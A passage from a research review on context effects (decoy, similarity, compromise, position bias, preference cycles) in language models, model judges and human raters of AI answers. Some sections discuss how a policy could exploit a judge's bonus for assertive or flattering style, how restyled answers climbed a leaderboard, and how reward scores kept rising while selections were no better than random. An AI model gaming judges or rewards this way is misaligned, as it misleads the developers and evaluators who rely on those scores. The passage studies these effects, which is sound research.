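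Some of the negative scores have nothing to do with decoys. DaVinci nearly always picked the last option. A model that does so will choose the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, for a score of −0.17, which is almost exactly what DaVinci got. Flan-T5 scored −0.18 for a different reason. It chose the more expensive product nearly every time even without a decoy, so the target's share could hardly rise, and it sometimes chose the decoy when the decoy cost even more. Tuning may therefore matter mainly because it gets a model to use the prices and ratings at all, since a model that chooses by position has no preference that a decoy could shift.

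GPT-4 scored 0.38 when the target was the more expensive option and 0.05 when it was the cheaper one. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), a model of shopping by AI agents, adds 0.4 to the appeal of any product with a decoy beside it and cites Itzhak and colleagues. The 0.4 is an assumption, because the scores Itzhak and colleagues report vary in sign and measure changes in choice shares, not in appeal.

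Later tests have also produced conflicting results. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) reports that several GPT models show attraction, compromise and similarity effects. They also show repulsion, in which a decoy drives choices away from the option it resembles. The effects also appeared when the researchers asked the models for suggestions or lists of pros and cons. According to the published abstract, which gives no effect sizes, the pattern of effects differs somewhat from the human one.

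He and Liu (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, found small positive decoy effects in GPT-4o (0.04) and two Llama 3 models (0.13 and 0.10), but a large negative one in GPT-4o-mini (−0.39). Telling GPT-4o to be conscientious raised its score to 0.23. These scores may not measure the decoy effect reliably, because some of the supposed decoys were not worse than the target in every respect. In the phone problem, the target cost $800 or $900, while the supposed decoy cost $600, $850 or $1,000. Some buyers would sensibly accept a weaker battery for a much lower price.

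*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a cleaner test, which compared 501 people with their "digital twins", language models that received each person's earlier survey answers and predicted that person's choices. The problems, about printers, televisions and phone plans, were newly written, so the models could not have seen them in training. The prompt told the models to allow for human biases. The people showed an attraction effect, but the twins did not. For compromise, the people showed no overall effect and the twins showed a significant reversed one, choosing an option less often when a third option made it the middle one. Overall, the twins chose the target far more often than the people did, so, as with Flan-T5, there may have been too little room for a decoy to raise that share and reveal an attraction effect.

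### Newer models and shopping agents

Most studies of newer models change something other than the set of options. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between a standard product and a premium one. They first described the purchase either as a pleasure, such as a treat, or as a practical matter, such as a routine replacement. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the purchase was described as a pleasure. Neither using larger models nor having them reason in writing reliably reduced this effect. So capability alone does not make a model's choices independent of context, although the purpose of a purchase may be relevant to the choice in a way that a decoy is not.

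Two studies gave AI agents three or more options but did not test a decoy. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), agents chose among three products, and having the highest rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 91 percentage points for GPT-5 and 98 for OpenAI's o3. A decoy could change almost nothing when preferences are that strong. *PriceBench* (2026), which tested booking agents, found that the price ranking from two-option choices largely reappeared with three options. Scores fitted to two-option choices also predicted 42 to 52% of choices from five options, compared with 20% for guessing. Fairly stable preferences therefore carry over from small sets to larger ones, though there could still be shifts of a few points that this test would not detect.

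### Adding labels to a question with a right answer

The most careful test of adding an option gives evidence against an attraction effect. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model in October 2026. Jev classified news stories by topic and customer messages, such as banking requests, by purpose. Every item had a correct label.

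For each item, A was the right label and B was the wrong label to which Jev gave the highest probability. The main analysis used 647 items on which both labels had a probability of at least 5%. The researchers measured the log-odds, ln(P(A)/P(B)), before and after adding a third label. If independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds, the log-odds stay the same. The third label was off-topic, random, similar to A, similar to B or a paraphrase of B.

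Jev gives slightly different probabilities when asked the same question twice, so the log-odds would move a little even if the third label had no effect. To correct for this, the researchers ran every option set twice. Let Δ be the measured shift, n₂ the difference between the two runs with two labels and n₃ the difference between the two runs with three. For each item they computed

y = Δ² − (n₂² + n₃²)/2.

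If the noise in each measurement is independent, Δ² is on average the true squared shift plus the noise variance of both sets. Identical runs differ only by noise, and the square of their difference is on average twice the noise variance of their set. Subtracting half the sum of the two squared differences from Δ² therefore gives, on average, the true squared shift. For example, if the measured shift is 0.40 and the repeat differences are 0.30 and 0.20, the corrected squared shift is 0.16 − 0.065 = 0.095, and its square root is 0.31. The corrected squared shift can be negative for a single item, so the researchers averaged over items before taking the root.

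Every type of added label moved the log-odds on both main datasets, typically by 0.20 to 0.52 after the correction, which multiplies or divides the odds by 1.2 to 1.7. Even an off-topic label that got at most 0.1% of the probability moved the log-odds by more than 0.20. Jev's final choice was affected less. On the banking messages, most added labels changed its top choice for 5 to 6% of items, and a paraphrase changed it for 15%. Repeating an identical call changed it for 1%.

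The average direction of the shift fits a similarity effect, not an attraction effect. A label similar to B moved the log-odds 0.10 toward A, which raises the odds of the right answer by about 10%. This is close to the similarity effect that Bakshi and colleagues found when model judges saw a related third answer. But a label similar to A, which should have hurt A, had no detectable effect when it came last in the list and moved the log-odds 0.10 toward A when it came first. A label similar to B also helped A more when it came first. Similarity therefore explains the result for labels like B, but the order of the list also has an effect.

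The paraphrase test shows how far Jev treats two wordings of B as the same option. If independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds, the paraphrase should get as much probability as B and take it from A and B in proportion to their original shares. If Jev treats the paraphrase as a duplicate, A should keep its share and the two wordings should split B's.

| | A (right) | B (wrong) | Paraphrase of B |
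|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding it | 66% | 34% | – |
| Expected under IIA | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| Expected for a duplicate | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Observed | 64% | 24% | 12% |

A kept nearly all of its probability, as it should when the new option is a duplicate. But the paraphrase got only about a third of the two wordings' combined share, not half. A developer who read Jev's output as a measure of each label's quality would conclude that B had become much worse, when only the list had changed.

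Padding the list with unrelated labels increased the typical shift from 0.26 with four labels to 1.02 with 255. Other questions in the same call had almost no effect on the answer. This fits a model that processes one question's options together, so that each option's score depends on the others.

### The price of judging each option alone

Asking a separate yes/no question about each label, so that no label competes with another, fixed the context effect. The typical change in the ratio of the yes-probabilities was at most 0.02. But picking the label with the highest yes-probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than having Jev choose from the list. With 128 labels, accuracy was 69.3% with separate questions and 84.9% with the list.

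Some of the sensitivity to context therefore seems to come with a useful ability to distinguish between labels. Two labels may each fit a message well enough to get a yes, and only a direct comparison shows which fits better. Scoring AI answers one at a time instead of judging them in groups could likewise reduce sensitivity to context but make it harder to tell which answer is better.

Satisfying IIA can also do harm. The researchers ran part of the test on Kev-4B, a small model that scores each option separately. Its log-odds barely moved, but adding a paraphrase of the wrong label lowered the right label's probability, as the IIA row of the table predicts. On the contested items, its accuracy fell from 75% with two labels to 58% with 255, while Jev's fell from 73% to 63%. A third system, which read probabilities from an ordinary language model with all the labels in its prompt, was the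 least stable, and one added label moved its log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10. Model judges also usually see all the answers in one prompt, so Jev's results may understate their sensitivity.

### When the middle of the list looks like a compromise

A preference for a position in the list can look like a compromise effect. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked three models to choose among CVs of similar quality and among paint colours for a child's room. With three options of lower quality, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku often chose whichever was listed second. GPT-4o-mini did so every time for one group of colours, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 83% of the time for another. With CVs, GPT-4o-mini favoured the middle position in three of four quality groups. Llama 3 8B did not show this preference, and for one group of colours it never chose the middle option.

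If an experimenter lists three AI answers from shortest to longest, a model that always picks the second will choose the medium-length answer every time and appear to prefer moderation. If the experimenter uses all six orders, each answer is second in two of them, so the model picks each one a third of the time. Valkanova and Yordanov averaged over the orders, and GPT-4's hiring decisions still showed signs of compromise. An evaluator who shows answers in only one order can't distinguish a preference for medium length from a tendency to pick the second answer.

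As DaVinci's scores show, averaging is not enough when the number of options changes, because the preference for a position can depend on that number. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) kept the wrong options fixed, moved the right one around the list, and found that models favored early options more strongly as the list grew. Replacing the third option with a different one avoids this problem, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) does this with whole AI answers.

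Choosing by position can be a harmless way of breaking ties, but it can also override a preference. The models in *Utility Engineering* (2025) chose by position mainly when they had little preference either way, and larger models did so less often. Yin and colleagues found that, with randomness in the output turned off, their models chose colours by position at least 98% of the time. When they turned randomness up and repeated the questions, the models showed a significant preference between the two colours in eight of twelve cases. In those cases, position had overridden a slight preference for one colour.

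### Why the two tests disagree

The most likely reason that GPT-4 showed attraction and Jev did not is that only the recruiters' decoy was a true decoy. A candidate with two years and five is worse than one with three and six, however the two qualities are weighted. For a label on a bank customer's message, the only relevant quality is how well it fits. On that single scale, a label that fits worse than B can't be a decoy for B, because either it also fits worse than A, or it fits better than A, in which case B is already better than A. The label similar to B was more like N, the near-copy in the burn example, for which theory predicts a similarity effect. The Jev result therefore counts against the idea that resemblance alone attracts choices, but not against the hiring result.

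Describing options with numbers probably makes the attraction effect more likely in models, as it does in people, but it isn't sufficient. The digital twins also chose among products described by price and quality, and they showed no attraction effect.

Jev's questions had right answers, unlike the recruiter's choice between equals, but the evidence that a right answer protects a judge from context is weak. People show attraction effects when they judge the size of shapes, and irrelevant text can mislead models even when the instructions determine the answer. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), five models had to choose a product by a stated rule, under which one product was best. Adding reviews about features that the rule did not mention more than doubled the probability that they chose the inferior product. Even reviews that criticized that product increased the probability. Context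 has less influence when one option is clearly better, but Jev gave the right label only 66% on average in the paraphrase test, so context could still have had a considerable effect.

The models also differ, since GPT-4 replied with a letter, while Jev, which does not generate text, returned probabilities. Running the hiring problem on Jev would separate the effect of the model from that of the task. The Jev researchers list dominated options, compromise and regularity among the tests they still have to do, and estimate that rerunning their existing experiments on a new version of the model would cost about $7.

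## Human raters of health pages and AI answers

A false health claim can look more believable beside a worse one. In a 2024 experiment, language models and crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, rated the credibility of search results about COVID-19. Both sometimes rated a false result higher when a more blatant falsehood appeared beside it, and the models did so across more topics and conditions than the workers. This may be a simple contrast between the two falsehoods. The blatant falsehood was also less credible than the true results, so it was not a decoy in the strict sense. A higher rating also does not mean readers would have picked the false result over a true one.

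### Decoys among search results

In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) asked crowd workers to rank three documents from most to least relevant to a search topic. The documents came from collections of web pages, news stories and medical journal articles. Document A was relevant to the topic and B was not. The third document was either C, which resembled B but matched the topic less well, or D, an irrelevant document that resembled neither A nor B. Eickhoff prepared 50 of these sets from each collection and showed the documents in random order.

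Workers ranked B as the most relevant document 12% of the time when it appeared with D and 35% when it appeared with C. The difference is about as large as the increase for one car in the 1982 decoy experiments, and it is the opposite of a similarity effect. Random answering can't explain it, because both groups saw three documents. Since B was irrelevant, showing C instead of D made the judgments worse.

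The weak point is the choice of C. Eickhoff classed it as worse than B using BM25, a formula that scores how well a document's words match a query, but did not check whether readers could see the difference. C was also worse than A, so as a decoy it could favour B only if readers found it easier to compare with B than with A. Shubatt and Yang's model of the decoy effect requires this condition, which is plausible because B and C share much of their wording. But a worker who doesn't understand a medical topic might also take two similar documents as a hint about what the searcher wanted. B would then gain from its similarity to C even if C was no worse. Repeating the test with an equally good C would help to separate the explanations, because only the hint explanation predicts that B and C together would gain on A.

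Eickhoff also used the workers' labels to train search engines. Labels from the three-document task matched expert judgments 71% of the time, compared with 79% when workers judged one document at a time. On a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1, a ranking system trained on the three-document labels scored 0.23 on web pages and 0.26 on news, compared with 0.28 and 0.32 for one trained on the single-document labels. On medical articles the drop, from 0.24 to 0.22, was not statistically significant. Biased labels can therefore damage a trained system, but the decoy may not have caused all of the damage. Workers in the comparison group answered yes or no about each document, while the others ranked three, and only the top-ranked one counted as relevant. Converting rankings to labels this way may have caused some of the errors.

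Decoys may also influence people who are just searching. In *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) analysed logs from three earlier user studies, with 2,685 queries on 24 topics. They counted a document as having a decoy if the same results page included a similar but much less relevant document, and compared it with similar documents that had none. People were more likely to click on documents with a decoy and rated them more useful. In one of the three datasets, the effect on clicks was stronger for easier tasks, and people who knew less about the topic gave documents with a decoy higher ratings.

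That last result may be consistent with the earlier argument that a damaged medical answer works as a decoy mainly for experts, because a beginner can often see that a page is off topic, even though it may take an expert to spot a wrong instruction. The study is observational. A document with a similar neighbour may address the most common meaning of the query, which would make it more useful to most people regardless of the neighbour.

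### Human votes on AI answers

No controlled experiment appears to have tested attraction or compromise effects in people judging AI answers. The nearest evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four chatbot answers on one screen. Bakshi and colleagues looked for a similarity effect across 21 models in this dataset and found a clear shift only for Claude 2.0 and 2.1, two versions of the same Anthropic model. Having both versions on the screen shifted choices toward unrelated answers, raising the odds by about half (0.40 on the log-odds scale). The uncertainty is wide, ranging from an 8% increase to nearly a doubling. Bakshi and colleagues did not control which answers appeared together, and they did not look for attraction or compromise effects.

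Their analysis of Chatbot Arena helps to predict whether people would notice that a damaged copy of an answer is worse than the original, which they must do for the copy to work as a decoy. Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. One explanation is that the better of two answers is easier to identify when they differ in only a few details. But people also declared a tie in 44% of votes between versions, compared with 35% for unrelated models. A damaged copy might therefore lose clearly to the original or tie with it.

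### Swapped choices and inconsistent ratings

A decoy can influence people most when they have no firm preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, looked for signs that people lack firm preferences, using a method called choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose between two faces, the researchers secretly swapped the pictures, and most participants then explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

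Wu recruited 50 people online and showed each of them 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, participants had to explain their decision on a new page that showed only the answer they had picked. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four. One person had chosen an answer that explained the link between Lucifer and the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

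It does not follow that these people had no preference. To report a swap, participants must remember the wording of a text they have just read and be willing to say that the page is wrong. To show a stable preference, they only need to pick the same answer again when both are in front of them. Wu's own data suggest that these abilities can come apart:

| Participant's explanation after a swap | Trials out of 200 |
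|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 18 |
| Matched the answer originally chosen | 69 |
| Matched the swapped-in answer | 42 |
| Too vague to match either | 71 |

In more than a third of the trials, participants gave reasons that fitted their real choice even though they did not report the swap. Language models sorted the explanations into these groups, with manual checks. Many of the pairs may also have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time. The 91% is not an estimate of how many training labels are wrong, because Wu swapped the answers after participants had voted, which nobody does in ordinary data collection.

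Asking people to judge the same pair twice is a more direct test of stability. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons of AI answers, without seeing their earlier verdicts. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had originally called one answer much better and 59% when slightly better. The scale included "about the same", so some changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other answer. Ten people are too few for precise figures, but the pattern suggests that raters have preferences, which are weak when the answers are close.

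Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings express no preference. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as ratings with no real opinion behind them and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. They selected these cases for inconsistency, so the figures do not show how common either type is among ratings in general.

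They then studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. The more consistent half of the raters rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. In a calculation with the small groups of raters typical of preference data, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

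So the choice of raters can change the labels, but the raters who remain after filtering are not necessarily right. A rater who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so selecting for consistency may partly select people who rate almost every request as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtering would improve a reward model.

Carelessness could explain much of this inconsistency without any theory of how people form preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and depend on the content. Repeated ratings of a greeting varied for no apparent reason. The variation was easier to explain for a neutral reply to a question about whether a celebrity was a good role model, since a rater could see the reply as balanced on one day and evasive on another.

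Together, these studies make it more plausible that raters form part of their preference during the task. If they do, a third answer could influence them by drawing attention to a quality on which one of the other two is strong. But neither Wu nor Ghafouri and colleagues added or removed an answer. When a person rates the same greeting at 10 and then at 100 while the options stay the same, the change is judge error rather than a context effect.

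Model judges have related weaknesses. Wu had each of fifteen models choose between two answers, then calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. The models had an advantage over the human participants because their earlier replies were still in the conversation. When Wu limited those replies to a bare choice without reasons, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Social pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly told thirteen of the models which answer they had chosen, but said the other was much better and urged them to reconsider, the median model gave way 91% of the time. None of these conditions involved a third answer either.

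### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

Wu also tested how unreliable labels affect training by reversing the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of 160,800 training pairs. The main outcome was the reward margin, the average difference in score between the answers people preferred and the ones they rejected. The margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were reversed for a reward model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were reversed for one with 2 billion. But the share of test pairs that the reward model put in the right order fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed, and by 4.5 points when 30% were.

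Simple arithmetic shows why the order survives. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability p, and a share s of the labels is reversed at random. In the training data, A then wins with probability

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s = 0.5 + (1 − 2s)(p − 0.5).

Wrong labels move every win rate toward 50%, but none crosses it as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. With 30% reversed, an 80% preference for A becomes 62%, so the scores end up closer together but in the same order.

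A decoy effect can change the preference order because it always pushes in the same direction. If people prefer B by 51 to 49, a decoy that shifts three points from B to A puts A ahead by 52 to 48. Collecting more labels under the same conditions only makes the reward model more confident in the wrong order. Wu's thresholds of 16% and 33% therefore can't be used to estimate how strong a decoy effect could be before it harms training.

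Labeling errors also do more damage when they fall on close pairs, where a decoy has the most influence. In two further tests, Wu reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs whose answers had the closest scores or those whose scores were furthest apart. With the close pairs reversed, the smaller reward model ranked about 40% of test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels, compared with 23% when the clear-cut pairs were reversed.

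Wu tested how bad labels affect the choice of answers by having a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and using reward models to pick the best. When scored by the reward model trained on the original labels, the picks of a model trained with half its labels reversed were no better than random. Yet that model's scores for its own picks kept rising as the number of available answers grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. Wu did not train a policy on these rewards, so the result shows poor selection among existing answers, not reward hacking.

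### An experiment with human raters

Existing methods could be used to test people directly. An experimenter could start with a health question, such as how to treat a mild burn, and two answers, A and B, that people choose about equally often. The experimenter would then write a damaged copy of each, A-minus and B-minus, of the kind described earlier.

A separate group of raters would then compare the answers two at a time. A should beat A-minus much more reliably than B does, and B should beat B-minus much more reliably than A does. Before the main test, the experimenter would drop any set that fails this check, to avoid repeating the dispute over the consumer experiments.

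In the main test, each rater would see A, B and a randomly chosen third answer, and pick the best of the three. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* applies the same kind of swap to model judges but keeps A and B in a fixed order. With people, it would be better to use all six orders equally often, which would also reveal whether the effect depends on having the decoy next to its target. If A is the shorter of the two main answers, one set of conditions can test all three effects:

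| Third answer | Effect tested | Predicted change in A's share of the choices between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A-minus | attraction | up |
| B-minus | attraction | down |
| An equally good paraphrase of A | similarity | down |
| An answer much shorter than A | compromise | up |
| An answer much longer than B | compromise | down |

Every condition has three answers, which avoids the distortion from careless picks. Adding a condition with only A and B would also test regularity.

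Some raters should judge the same set again a few days later. If the 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is typical, about a third of their verdicts will change. A rater who picks A when A-minus is shown and later picks B when B-minus is shown may therefore just be inconsistent. The direction of the changes is more useful than their number. If A and B are equally popular, noise alone should produce about as many switches toward A as toward B, whereas a decoy should produce more switches toward its target, as in the 1982 experiment.

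The experiment would have to be large. Among the 501 people in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, the attraction effect was only about 2.6 times its standard error, so a study a quarter of the size would probably have missed it. Decoys had only small effects in the experiment on house rents. Suppose A's share of the choices between A and B is five percentage points higher with A-minus than with B-minus. The experimenter would need about 1,570 votes for A or B in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. A three-point difference would take about 4,360. These figures assume independent votes, so an experiment that collects many votes from each rater would need more.

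The raters should include both nurses and people without medical training, because A-minus could make raters who notice the damage more likely to choose A, but take votes from A among raters who miss it.

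## Model judges ranking AI answers when the third answer is swapped

In an appendix to *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa, Durrett and Niekum ran a simple version of this experiment on two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They took prompts and AI answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Each model ranked two answers to the same prompt, A and B, once alongside a third answer, C, and once alongside a different one, D. The researchers counted how often the order of A and B reversed.

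| Judge | Changed answer listed last | Changed answer listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |

Swapping the third answer appears to be the most direct test so far of whether it affects a judgment between two others, A and B. Both sets contain three answers, so the number of options can't explain a reversal. The judges also ranked all the answers instead of picking one, which rules out vote-splitting. A judge with a fixed ranking would never reverse A and B, however closely the new answer resembled one of them. If a judge does reverse them, either the swap affected its verdict or the verdict would have varied without it.

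### How often a judge reverses without a new answer

Tripathi and colleagues do not report how often the order of A and B reversed when the judges ranked the same three answers twice. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this kind of inconsistency for pairs of answers. Two OpenAI models judged each of 29 pairs 50 times, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair. With the temperature set to zero to minimize randomness in the models' output, the figure was 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other.

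Two runs disagree more often than one run disagrees with the majority. If there are only two possible verdicts and a share f of runs goes against the majority, two independent runs disagree with probability 2f(1 − f). For the two models with randomness set to zero, this probability is at most about 5% and 15%, so noise alone could produce reversal rates like those of the Llama judges. But Yagubyan used different judges and deliberately chose closely matched answers, so these figures are not a baseline for the Llama test.

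A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt may still change it after an irrelevant edit. When Yagubyan reworded the judging instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Replacing answer C with answer D changes the text of a whole answer, so some reversals may be unrelated to how the answers compare.

At least two things could explain the higher rates when the changed answer came first. Llama models process text from left to right, so an answer at the start of the list can affect both how the model encodes A and B and how it then ranks them, while an answer at the end can affect only the ranking. Alternatively, the judges may favour whichever answer comes first. When the changed answer was last, whichever of A and B came first had that advantage in both sets, which could have kept it ahead despite a small influence from the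 third answer. The researchers kept A and B in the same order throughout, so the results can't separate these explanations.

The reversals also can't count as decoy effects. C and D were ordinary answers from the dataset. The researchers did not choose them to be worse than A but not worse than B, and some may have been better than both. The published rates don't show whether the answer that gained was the one a decoy would have helped.

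Four comparisons would separate the possible causes:

| What the judge ranks in two runs | What reversals measure |
|---|---|
| The same three answers both times | random variation |
| A, B and C, then A, B and a lightly reworded C | sensitivity to any change in the text |
| A, B and C, then A, B and an equally good D | dependence on the third answer, if more frequent than in the rows above |
| A, B and a damaged A, then A, B and a damaged B | a decoy effect, if A does better in the first run |

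In the last comparison, as in the proposed experiment with human raters, the direction of the reversals matters more than their number. If 71 of 1,000 sets reversed, noise alone would produce about 35 reversals each way, even if the judge usually prefers one of the two answers. If 50 of the 71 favoured the answer whose damaged copy was present, the result would be more than three standard deviations from an even split.

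Repeat runs also need to be checked for cached responses. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), Anand reports that 99.8% of repeated calls initially returned a stored copy of the first response. A researcher who missed this would conclude that the judge had no noise and attribute every reversal to the third answer.

### Assertive, wordy and flattering answers

The main experiment in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* changed one of the two answers instead of adding a third. It used MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which six chatbots had answered the same questions. Four judge models from the Llama and Qwen families first judged pairs of answers. Another model then rewrote each losing answer to sound assertive, wordy or flattering, with instructions to keep all the facts and mistakes. One chatbot had calculated that 15 people boarded a bus, when the right answer was 38. The assertive version read,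 "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus."

Rewriting the losing answer in a new style reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts, but only about 9% of those based on scoring each answer alone from 1 to 7. All three styles worked about equally well, and the larger judges were no more resistant than the smaller ones. The experiment had no control in which the losing answer was paraphrased without a change of style, so noise and the rewriting itself may account for some of the reversals.

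A second dataset used a criterion that a program could check. Each prompt contained a question and three formatting rules, and the judges were told to consider only the formatting. When one answer broke one or two rules and the other broke none, making the faulty answer assertive sharply reduced the judges' accuracy in pairwise comparisons but barely changed the accuracy of single scores.

This is a bias toward a feature, like a preference for longer answers, rather than a context effect, because the losing answer itself changed. If a judge adds a fixed bonus to any assertive answer, an ordinary reward model can learn the bonus as part of each answer's score. A policy could then exploit it by writing assertively, without any third answer.

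A fixed bonus doesn't by itself explain why the effect was so much larger in pairs. Single scores may be too coarse to show a small bias. When two answers followed the formatting rules equally well, their single scores were identical 85 to 93% of the time, but the judges declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of pairwise comparisons. A small bonus can decide a close comparison without moving a score from 6 to 7. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), making recordings louder did not change the average score they got from a model that judges speech, but the model preferred the louder version in 59% of direct comparisons.

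The other explanation is that seeing two answers side by side makes a judge give more weight to style. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that model judges preferred wordy and authoritative answers more strongly in pairwise comparisons than when scoring each answer alone. Having judges reason about each answer separately before comparing the two reduced this bias. Coarse scores can't explain that improvement, because the final verdict was still a comparison. Showing answers side by side therefore probably magnifies the bias, although nobody has measured how much of the gap between 35% and 9% comes from this.

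Pairwise comparisons have some advantages over single scores. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, found that model judges' comparisons were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate than their single scores. Anand estimated how reliably one judge could distinguish AI systems given unlimited questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the result was 0.986 for pairwise comparisons and at most 0.93 for single scores from current judges. But a reliable judge can still be inaccurate, since one that always rewards assertiveness will very reliably separate assertive systems from modest ones.

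Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether style could raise a chatbot's position on a leaderboard. They ranked the six MT-Bench chatbots by Elo score, a rating calculated from wins and losses, and had a model make the answers of the bottom three more assertive. When the judges compared the answers again, those three (GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B) rose considerably. They moved less in a ranking based on scoring each answer separately.

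The two rankings are not directly comparable because they had different chatbots at the bottom. The lowest three by single scores included GPT-4, generally considered the strongest of the six, which suggests that a ranking can be hard to manipulate and still measure quality poorly. No chatbot learned the assertive style through training. But the pairwise result shows that a chatbot can win more often by sounding assertive, without better content, and that this is simpler than creating a decoy.

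### Preference cycles

Tripathi and colleagues had the Llama 3 judges compare UltraFeedback answers in pairs to look for inconsistencies such as cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The 70B model preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 7.6% of cases, and the 8B model did so in 10.8%.

A cycle can occur without any effect of the choice set. Suppose a judge always prefers the answer that is better on more qualities:

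| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A judge that sees only two answers at a time, and always picks the one that is better on at least two of accuracy, tone and brevity, can have preferences that form a cycle. For example, A can beat B on accuracy and tone, B can beat C on accuracy and brevity, and C can beat A on brevity and tone.

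A choice-set effect can also occur without a cycle. In pairwise comparisons, a judge may prefer B to A and both of them to D, yet rank A above B when all three appear together. A researcher needs verdicts on the same pair in two different sets to find a choice-set effect, and verdicts on three different pairs to find a cycle.

Noise can produce cycles even when a judge has a consistent underlying ranking. Suppose the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, preferring A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, and therefore A to C 94% of the time. If the judge compares each pair once, the chance of a cycle in either direction is

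0.8 × 0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.94 ≈ 7.5%.

This is close to the rate for Llama 3 70B. Tossing a coin for each verdict would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

In the more recent *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), six models, including GPT-5.4 mini, compared school reading texts and student essays, and the rate of strict cycles was 0.0% for every model on both datasets. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. In the most common violation of transitivity, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. This happened in 4 to 29% of all triples, depending on the model. It can be reasonable, since two differences too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one.

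Ties may explain part of the difference from the Llama results, because "not A to C" also covers a tie between A and C. Another difference is that Brocai and Becker used texts written by people, not AI answers.

Other results suggest that noise and position bias are not the only causes. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, also averaged over both orders of the answers but counted even a slight lean as a preference. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent on 4 to 8% of prompts, most often when the three chatbots were about equally good. Some inconsistencies remained on prompts where the order of the answers changed no verdict. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested models' moral choices against several statistical models that allow for noisy answers, and often found that no ranking of moral principles fitted the choices.

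When developers compare every answer with a fixed reference, inconsistent pairwise verdicts can make the ranking depend on the reference they choose. Xu, Ruis and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots by their win rates against a reference chatbot, using each of the 20 as the reference in turn. Only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank throughout. A policy trained to beat one reference could therefore improve its win rate more against that reference than against others.

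Cycles and choice-set effects may still share a cause. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, propose that model judges change their criteria depending on which answers they are comparing. To test this, they had judges write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. Verdicts that changed with the order of the answers became 16% less common, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking fell by 11%. Most of the inconsistency remained, and some of the improvement may have come from written criteria reducing ordinary errors. If shifting criteria also cause reversals when the third answer changes, fixing the criteria in advance should make those reversals less common.

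## Model judges grading many items in one prompt

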